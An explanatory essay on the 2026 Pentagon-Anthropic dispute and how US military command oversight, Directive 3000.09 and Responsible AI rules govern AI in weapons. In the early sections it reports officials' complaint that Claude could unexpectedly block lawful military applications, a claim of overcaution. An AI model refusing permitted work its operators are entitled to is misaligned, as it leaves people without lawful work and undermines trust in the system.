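# Military Command Oversight, Company Usage Policies and the Governance of AI in Weapons

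## The 2026 dispute and the question it raised

The United States military uses artificial intelligence to analyze intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons. The military can limit that use through its own orders and policies, the company that makes an AI model can limit it through its terms of sale, and Congress can limit it by statute. In early 2026 the military and Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, disagreed over these limits. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", with the law as the only limit. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits of its own, and the Pentagon stopped using its products.

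Other companies' models now do the work that Claude did, but the dispute did not resolve the underlying disagreement over whether the military's own command structures are enough to govern AI in weapons if company limits are removed.

### From contract to blacklist

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI company to make a deal to work on classified military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. It had help from Palantir, a defense software contractor that offered Claude on its own systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The Oxford policy researcher Brianna Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the administration accepted the company's restrictions on use at the time.

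The Pentagon's position changed on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave acquisition officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

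By February the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to accept that standard. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official explained the impatience with Anthropic. The official argued that the limits of Anthropic's exclusions were unclear, and that the military could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses with a vendor or if Claude unexpectedly blocked an application. OpenAI, Google and xAI were more flexible.

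Two incidents made matters worse, and the parties disagree about what happened in each. The official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude had played a part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. In the other incident, according to a defense official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile if one were heading for the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defense. Both accounts reflect officials' fear that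 a supplier could have a say in the middle of an operation.

Hegseth and Amodei met on Tuesday 24 February, and the Pentagon set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. that Friday. Officials said that if Anthropic refused, they might blacklist the company and might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to take the technology anyway. Anthropic received a last round of contract language overnight. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026), a company spokesperson said the language was presented as a compromise but contained legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

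Anthropic refused on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as the two uses the company would not support. He wrote that neither use had ever been part of its contracts with the department and that, to the company's knowledge, neither exclusion had slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

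On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to switch to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. Formal notice followed on 4 March, and the Pentagon made it public the next day. Its statement, carried in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), said the designation took effect immediately. The label comes from laws meant to keep compromised suppliers out of defense systems. Rosen notes that the government had historically applied the statute Hegseth invoked to vendors linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei, and had not publicly shown why a dispute over contract terms belonged in the same class. Anthropic sued, and a federal appeals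 court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

When the designation came, the military was reportedly relying on Claude extensively in its war with Iran, and removing it took time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Later that month, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS in October that the replacement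 had had no operational impact. Sankar also said that the ability to switch models drives Palantir's commercial growth, which gave him a reason to make the change sound easy.

### Chains of command, usage policies and kinds of weapon

The chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense and the commanders to the person who uses a weapon, and everyone in it answers to the person above. Command oversight is the set of controls the military applies to itself along this chain: orders, rules of engagement (which tell troops when they may fire), legal advice, reviews of new weapons, testing, investigation and discipline.

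A usage policy comes from outside that line. It is a company's written terms for what customers may do with its AI, and it binds the military only through the contract. Technical safeguards are separate features of a model or its hosting that refuse, block or record certain uses. A company can prohibit a use in writing but be unable to detect it, and a model can refuse a request that the contract permits. The official who complained to Axios about Claude unexpectedly blocking applications was describing this second problem.

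Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human input once a person has activated it. The definition includes weapons that a human supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that a human has selected. A decision-support system is software rather than a weapon. It finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, and a human makes the decision.

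For decades, navies have used autonomous guns, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, to defend warships against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx detects a missile by radar, tracks it and fires without a sailor approving each shot, because the missile may be seconds away and approval would come too late. The gun is an autonomous weapon even though a sailor can switch it off.

A homing drone is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a particular target, such as a tank, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. This classification depends largely on the drone staying with that tank. If it lost sight of the tank behind trees and locked on to a different vehicle, it would be attacking a target that no person had selected.

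The remaining case is a language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve. This is decision support, which in principle leaves the most to human judgment, but it can also affect far more strikes than a single gun or drone. In the interview that Stan reports, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Sankar's point was that AI does not pick the targets and that targeting remains a process. But four hours for 1,000 strikes is about fourteen seconds each. Other staff may review the plan afterwards, so the figure does not prove that nobody looks closely, but it is a reason not to assume close human review just because a system is labelled "decision support".

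Anthropic's exclusion does not follow these categories. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. A naval gun with a sailor ready to switch it off is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but arguably not fully autonomous by Anthropic's. The homing drone is permitted, since Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". The target list is also permitted, provided that a person decides. Fortune raised the possibility that the whole dispute rested on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice, and for weapons that is at least partly right.

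### What each side argued

The Pentagon argues that the law and the chain of command already govern the use of force, and that the government, not a private company, should have the final say on how the military uses its tools. In its view, a supplier that keeps its own exclusions can hold up a lawful operation at a critical moment, so the contract should contain no limits beyond those in law.

Anthropic argues that today's AI models are not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that the guardrails for deploying such weapons do not yet exist. The military makes military decisions, but a company may decline to supply its product for a few uses that it considers unsafe or that the law does not yet adequately address.

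The two positions on weapons are closer than the language of the dispute suggests. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Amodei, for Anthropic, acknowledged that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on who would decide if the Pentagon's intentions changed. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy in the Biden administration, told the same newspaper that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic worried about misuse.

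Rosen takes neither side. Rosen argues that companies stepped in with usage policies because clear institutional rules were missing, and that a contract cannot replace such rules. The gaps predate the Trump administration, and policymakers are responsible for filling them. This is the argument for action by Congress, and it counts against relying on the Pentagon's internal policies as much as against relying on Anthropic's terms.

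### What "suffices" could mean

On the eve of the deadline, Michael gave the shortest version of the Pentagon's case: "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). That is true of any armed force, and no controls will prevent every wrongful or mistaken strike, with or without AI. It is therefore more useful to take "enough" to mean that there are good grounds for this trust, since it cannot mean that nothing goes wrong. Five questions help establish whether those grounds exist, and they apply equally to command oversight, company terms and acts of Congress.

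1. Does a written standard cover the use? Under an "all lawful purposes" contract the military takes on whatever limits the law contains and no others, so a gap in the law becomes a gap in the contract. Michael said that federal law and Pentagon policies already bar the use of AI for autonomous weapons. Rosen describes the main policy, Directive 3000.09, as a requirement for rigorous testing before deployment, which is a condition and not a ban. Rosen adds that neither law nor policy has dealt adequately with the harm to civilians that decision-support systems can contribute to.

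2. Who can change or waive it? Congress can bind the Pentagon by statute, while the Pentagon can rewrite an internal directive on its own authority. Hegseth's January memorandum also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and it named testing and certification among the areas in which officials should clear away obstacles. Company terms are no firmer by nature, since a company can revise its policy or bargain it away. Anthropic's complaint about the final contract language was a complaint of this kind: the safeguards would have been in the text, and the Pentagon could have set them aside.

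3. Does anyone independent of the operation check? A commander who wants a strike to go ahead is a poor judge of whether the software behind it deserves belief. Independence is a matter of degree. A military lawyer stands at some distance from the operation, an inspector general further off, and a court or a congressional committee outside the chain of command altogether. A company's engineers are outside it too, though their employer has a customer to keep.

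4. Would a breach be noticed? Much of this work happens on classified networks, where few people can see how anyone uses a model. Claude also reached military users through another contractor's software, which put a further layer between Anthropic and the use of its product. If the official's disputed story about the Maduro raid is accurate, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether its own model had been involved.

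5. Does anything follow from a breach? Inside the military the answer might be discipline, prosecution or an order to withdraw a system. Congress can hold hearings and cut off money. A company can sue over a broken contract or stop supplying the model, and the second threat is only as strong as the customer's need for that particular product. In February an official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because rival models were "just behind" in specialized government uses. The Pentagon had replaced it about seven months later.

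## What command oversight of weapons consists of

Emil Michael's appeal to trust the military relies on command oversight, which begins before troops receive a weapon and continues after they have used it. Most of the controls of this oversight are much older than modern AI and apply to rifles as well as drones. The exception is Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote for autonomy in weapons and which adds to the ordinary requirements for testing and approval.

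### Legal review of a new weapon

Lawyers in the military departments review a new weapon before the military acquires it. Defense Department Directives 2311.01, on the law of war program, and 5000.01, on acquisition, require this review. In the Army, the office of the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior lawyer, conducts it. The reviewers check whether a treaty or other rule bans the weapon, whether its design would cause needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that troops could not direct it at a military target. They judge the weapon by its intended use, so later controls have to address the risk that a commander will use an approved weapon unlawfully.

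The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the same duty to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modifications of existing ones. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before troops receive it, both in coordination with the department's general counsel.

Modifications matter more for a drone than for a rifle, since new software can change what the drone attacks without changing how it looks. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, call it a "now-familiar point" that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries. If a manufacturer updates its recognition software every few weeks, someone has to decide which updates are large enough to need another legal review, and the directive sets no threshold for that.

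### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The department issued the directive in November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted it, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update. The revision changed the text more than the substance. Horowitz, whose office handled policy on emerging weapons at the time, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

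The directive applies throughout the Department of Defense, from the design of a weapon to its use in combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and any system that is not a weapon system. It binds only the department's own organizations, so it does not cover the CIA.

Its definitions distinguish a naval gun in automatic mode from a homing drone, but many cases depend on two details in the glossary. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not, so an operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a target.

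A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" what the operator selected, so its class depends on how the department intends to use it as well as what it can do. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

The directive requires the Department of Defense to design all these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means human involvement in the broader decisions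 about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. A commander who releases a drone over a stretch of desert for an hour, knowing what it will attack there, might meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

Officials and commentators often describe the policy as stricter than this. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that they cite a requirement for a human in the loop "that doesn't even exist". *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that in practice the standard requires people to remain able to understand, intervene in and override a system. The policy's text partly supports this interpretation. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input. But the policy's definition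 of an autonomous weapon is not limited to supervised weapons that an operator can stop, so it leaves room for one that nobody can call back once it is out of radio contact.

The flexibility has a reasonable purpose, because the Phalanx would be useless under the strict rules that a drone hunting in a city needs. But it also means that an outsider cannot tell from the text whether a given weapon complies. Officials decide that case by case, and DefenseScoop (2023) found that they do not discuss which weapons have gone through review.

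Michael was therefore wrong to suggest in February that Pentagon policy bars AI in autonomous weapons, at least as far as this directive goes. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and the Congressional Research Service corrects news reports on the same point.

### Testing and approval to field

The service that wants the weapon also tests it, under the supervision of officials outside it. The undersecretary for research and engineering oversees tests during development. The director of operational test and evaluation, whose office Congress created, sets standards for testing under realistic conditions and approves the test plans of the largest programs.

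Testers must gather enough evidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy trying to defeat it. They must also look for unexpected behavior, check that AI components are robust, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The interface must show trained operators what the weapon is doing, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data behind it.

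The directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. It requires a design that minimizes "the probability and consequences of failures", which its glossary explains as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The drafters noted that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. A tester who finds that a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank once in 200 sightings cannot tell from the directive whether that is acceptable. The undersecretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

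Later changes to a weapon also need testing, to make sure new software has not weakened its safety features. The director of operational test and evaluation decides how much of the earlier testing to repeat.

An autonomous weapon that the directive does not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering before development and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

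At the earlier stage, the three officials check from the design and plans that the weapon would allow appropriate human judgment, stay within the commander's intended time and area, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the later stage, the service must have demonstrated that trained operators can use the weapon in this way. The officials also confirm that a legal review and tests under realistic conditions are complete, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use.

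Engineers can build and test an autonomous weapon without approval from the three officials until formal development begins. For a major program, that happens at "Milestone B", when the department commits to full engineering work, and for a smaller one it happens after a preliminary design review. A prototype still needs the later approval before the military puts it to operational use, because such use counts as fielding.

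This review is the most independent check on a weapon before it reaches troops, since none of the four officials works for the service that wants it. But all four work within the department, and one is in charge of buying weapons. They can reject a weapon that a service wants more easily than one that the secretary wants.

### Exemptions, the waiver and the ethical principles

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

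- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles or drones;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

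These weapons still have to go through legal review, testing and the ordinary acquisition process. The Congressional Research Service's primer describes the senior review as covering semi-autonomous systems too, but the directive itself exempts them unless they also have an autonomous mode.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive does not make clear who decides that an exemption applies. The heads of the services and agencies must submit weapons for review, so in practice the organization that wants a weapon classifies it first. A working group of officials from across the department advises that organization on request. Acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, but the three senior officials do not have to countersign the record. A service with a borderline weapon thus has some incentive to describe it as semi-autonomous.

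The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality remain in force.

When a weapon contains AI, the directive also requires consistency with the department's five ethical principles for AI, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. Personnel must remain responsible for AI and use it with appropriate judgment ("responsible"). The department must take steps to reduce unintended bias ("equitable"), and staff must be able to understand and audit the technology ("traceable"). AI must have well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life ("reliable"), and people must be able to switch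 off a system that behaves in unintended ways ("governable").

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks followed the ethical principles in May 2021 with a memorandum on putting them into practice. Its six tenets of "Responsible AI" covered governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. The tenets organize a management program more than they limit weapons. The ethical principles apply more widely than Directive 3000.09 because they cover AI in and out of combat, including software that is not part of a weapon. But they name no official who must sign off on that software before it is used. Their effect depends on whether managers turn words such as "traceable" into requirements that testers can check.

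### Rules of engagement, legal advice and unlawful orders

Once troops have a weapon, rules of engagement limit when they may fire it. The secretary of defense approves standing rules, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues as an instruction. Commanders add rules for particular operations. These rules can be much stricter than the law. For example, a commander could forbid using a drone's autonomous mode near a town, or require a second source of intelligence before anyone strikes a target that software proposed.

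Rules of engagement are the quickest way to put a new limit on military AI because a commander does not have to wait for Congress, a contract or a revised directive. Superiors can loosen such a limit just as quickly, and the public may never learn that it existed because the rules for an operation are often classified.

Directive 3000.09 links these orders to the earlier reviews by requiring the commanders in charge of operations to use a weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If the department approved a drone as semi-autonomous, a commander may not let it find its own targets without first getting specific approval.

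Military lawyers advise commanders on individual targets as well as on the rules. Directive 2311.01 requires that qualified legal advisers be available when commanders plan and carry out operations. A lawyer can warn that a building is a clinic or that a strike would probably kill too many civilians for its military value, but the commander makes the decision. Federal statute forbids anyone in the department to interfere with the independence of this advice, but the secretary can still replace the most senior lawyers, as Hegseth did with those of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The advice also depends on the information the lawyer is given. If software has labelled the clinic a command post, a careful lawyer with no other source may find the strike lawful.

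The person who receives an order to fire is a further check. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law, punishes disobedience only when the order was lawful. The department's law of war manual states that service members must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Under the rules for courts-martial, "I was following orders" is no defense if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley relied on that defense when he was tried for the 1968 killing of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A court-martial convicted him of murder, and the military's highest court upheld the conviction in 1973.

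This duty protects against flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Courts-martial otherwise presume that an order is lawful, and a subordinate who refuses it risks being wrong. The presumption keeps armies functioning, but it leaves the duty offering little protection against bad data. An order to strike the mislabelled clinic looks the same to the pilot as an order to strike a real command post, so the pilot has no reason to refuse.

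Autonomous weapons narrow the check in another way. A soldier who reaches a village and finds only civilians can hold fire, even if ordered to attack. With an autonomous weapon, the last person who could refuse is the one who launches it, perhaps an hour earlier and many miles away. Software might recognize some protected people or places and break off the attack, but testers have to verify that feature, because nobody can rely on software to act from conscience or legal duty.

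### Investigation and discipline

Directive 2311.01 requires a commander who receives credible information about a possible war crime to report it promptly up the chain of command, and it requires a thorough investigation. Commanders can appoint an officer to establish the facts. If the facts suggest a serious crime, criminal investigators, who belong to separate organizations in each service, take over. The department's inspector general can also examine a program or an incident, and a statute gives the office some protection from interference.

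To explain an error involving AI, an investigator needs a record of what the software showed, what the operator did and which version was running. The directive's audit requirement helps if a weapon produced the error, but it does not cover software outside the weapon. For that software, investigators have to rely on the broader principle that AI should be traceable.

Discipline ranges from a reprimand or loss of command to a trial by court-martial. Commanders make most of these decisions, but independent military prosecutors decide whether to bring charges of murder and manslaughter for offenses committed since late December 2023. An officer who ignored a known fault in a weapon could be charged with dereliction of duty. An officer who followed approved procedures and trusted a system that had passed its tests has probably committed no offense, even if civilians died.

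In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban-held site, and 42 people died. The military disciplined 16 people administratively but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had intended to strike a hospital. Criminal law is meant to distinguish error from crime in this way. If AI software makes such errors more frequent, however, courts-martial will do little to reduce them, and the military will have to rely on testing and approval instead.

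### Who can rewrite the directive

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Department of Defense order. Hicks approved the 2023 version as deputy secretary, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress. A 2017 amendment to *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) updated titles and references, and the 2023 version replaced the whole document.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version must fit the memorandum's wider policy of speeding up the adoption of AI, keeping it reliable and controllable, and ensuring that no company can block or disable a system troops depend on. That last aim addresses the fear that drove the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum does not specify how the rules on human judgment,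 testing or senior review should change.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the department would reduce that danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or gave operators less room for judgment. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies vehicles can attack friendly ones.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. There is no clear public sign that the department has issued the new version, so the 2023 text remains the one to go by. Other procedures for approving weapons have continued to change. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would already be exempt from senior review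 if they defend a base under an operator's supervision.

Congress has made it harder to change or waive the directive in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, the department must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, report any waiver, and submit a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. These duties are set by statute, so the department cannot drop them by itself. They give Congress information but no veto. Separate bills would write more of the rules into law.

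The directive is binding inside the department, and an official who ignores it can face discipline, but outsiders have almost no way to enforce it. The clause in the president's memorandum that denies any enforceable right covers only the memorandum. The directive has no such clause, and adding one would change little because the directive grants no rights to anyone outside the department. Courts sometimes hold an agency to its own rules, mainly where the rules protect the people whose cases the agency decides. They are unlikely to do so for a rule about which undersecretary approves a drone, so a family whose house the drone hit by mistake could not expect to win a lawsuit by showing that a signature was missing.

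### A drone that attacks a class of vehicles

Suppose the Army wants a drone with software that recognizes one model of enemy tank. An operator sends it to search ten square miles, and it attacks any tank of that model it finds.

The drone is armed and is not a mine or a hand-guided munition, so the directive applies. The operator chose an area and a type of vehicle. Since a model of tank is not a "specific target group", the drone selects its own targets and is an autonomous weapon. It is hunting and not defending anything, which rules out both exemptions for defensive weapons, and its explosive charge rules out the exemption for non-lethal force. The Army therefore needs approval from the three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Small changes to the case alter the result:

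| Change to the case | Is senior review necessary? |
|---|---|
| The operator picks out three particular tanks on a video feed, and the drone can attack only those | No. The operator selected the targets, so the drone is semi-autonomous |
| The drone has this mode and a separate mode for hunting by type | Yes. One of its intended modes is autonomous |
| The officials approved the drone for tanks in open desert, and the Army now wants it to find trucks in cities | Yes, if the new targets and surroundings differ substantially from what they approved |
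| The same software guides interceptors that protect a base from a swarm of drones, and an operator can stop them | No. The exemption for local defense applies |
| Troops in combat need the hunting drone within weeks | Yes, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |

The hardest case is a drone whose software could select targets by type on its own but whose instructions tell operators to select each tank. The Army could classify it as semi-autonomous based on that intended use, even though its hardware and software might be identical to those of the drone that needs two rounds of approval. Training and orders separate the two, and a commander under pressure can disregard those more easily than a physical limit. The directive forbids letting the drone select its own targets without new approval, but someone would have to notice the violation.

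### A language model that ranks targets

Suppose an officer uses a language model to read intelligence reports and produce a list of 50 possible targets, ranked by importance. The officer chooses from the list, and a separate unit carries out the strikes.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to the model if the model runs on an ordinary classified network and has no connection to a weapon. The three senior officials do not review it, and the directive's testing requirements do not apply. The duty to review the legality of new weapons probably does not apply either. The ethical principles still cover the model, and the law, rules of engagement and legal advisers still govern each strike.

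If engineers build the model into a missile launcher's fire-control system, the directive does apply, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators or rank selected targets. The launcher must go through legal review and testing, and its interface must help the operator make an informed choice. It remains exempt from senior review as long as the operator decides what to attack.

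Senior review becomes necessary when the officer no longer makes that selection. For example, if the launcher fires at the model's highest-ranked target unless the officer cancels within 30 seconds, it is a supervised autonomous weapon, because the officer can stop an attack but the system selects and engages targets without further input. The three officials must approve it unless it fits one of the defensive exemptions.

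If an officer approves all 50 targets with one click and the department treats that click as the officer's selection, the launcher stays semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time per target and does not require the officer to look at the evidence behind each one. A system that gives an officer 30 seconds to object to one target could therefore need senior review, while one that needs the officer to approve 50 targets in the same time might not.

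The exclusion of standalone software matters most for the dispute with Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon. The directive's senior review does not cover the known military uses of these models, which are mainly analysis and planning.

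*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which the defense analyst Bryan Clark called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either step would bring many more systems under review, including some that only sort reports, so the department would need a way to distinguish those from software that shapes a decision to strike.

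## How closely the military follows its own AI rules

For AI software that is not part of a weapon, the department's ethical principles and six Responsible AI tenets have an effect only if the people running a project apply them. The most detailed public evidence on whether they do comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy.

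### A survey of ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. Some identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

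Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and four said they had not. Finding risks is not necessarily a bad sign, because looking for them is part of following the tenets. The other four teams may have been building harmless software, or they may not have looked carefully.

Four officials said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets. Requirements are the written list of what a system must do, and they guide both the contractor who builds it and the testers who check it. A system can be safe even if none of its requirements reflect the tenets. But if the requirements don't include showing an operator why the software flagged a vehicle, for example, the contractor has no duty to build that feature and testers have no grounds to fail the system for lacking it.

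Seven of the ten officials expected someone to continuously monitor the system after deployment, and the other three did not know whether anyone would. Monitoring matters because software that recognizes vehicles well in summer may do worse in snow, and a test before deployment might not reveal this. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which could explain the uncertainty, although monitoring is easier to plan for early than to add later.

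The survey also found that most of the projects had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.

Two complaints from the survey bear directly on weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much military targeting takes place. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Command oversight of such a model depends partly on what its maker will disclose.

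GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common any of this is. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. If GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of such answers anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests because GAO did not pick the cases at random.

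Four projects without aligned requirements show that the department does not apply its tenets everywhere, but they are not enough to show that it generally ignores them. Officials were describing their own projects, so their admissions deserve more weight than their assurances. The survey also cannot show what the January 2026 AI strategy changed, because officials answered months before it.

A project that neglects the tenets may not have broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that people building AI understood the tenets to be important, but that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction. That makes them weaker than Directive 3000.09, which binds officials throughout the department.

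### The Responsible AI office

The division that helps the rest of the department apply the tenets received authority for ten positions in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. There were more than 100 known uses of AI for each person in the division. That ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work of applying the tenets with their own staff.

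Those services and agencies were meant to share problems and solutions through a Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that four organizations ran into problems during the gap that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others had done while it was trying to build its own oversight structure.

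The council stopped meeting before the Trump administration took office, so the new emphasis on speed does not fully explain the lapse. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet. As of April 2026, the department had also not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 Responsible AI plan.

The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but GAO had published the recommendations only eight days earlier. GAO found that the department had acted on an earlier recommendation by setting up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy needs updating.

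The Responsible AI division has also lost some of its independence. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which used to report to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the department put that office under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Michael already oversaw developmental testing and had a say in approving autonomous weapons, and the January strategy also gave him the job of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. He is now responsible both for speeding up the use of AI and for telling a service when its weapon is not ready.

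Hegseth defended this concentration of authority in a January speech, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He complained of councils that "coordinated but never decided" and projects that nobody owned. A single responsible official can settle disputes faster, and Congress knows whom to question if something fails. But an official whom Hegseth judges on speed has less reason to raise an objection beforehand.

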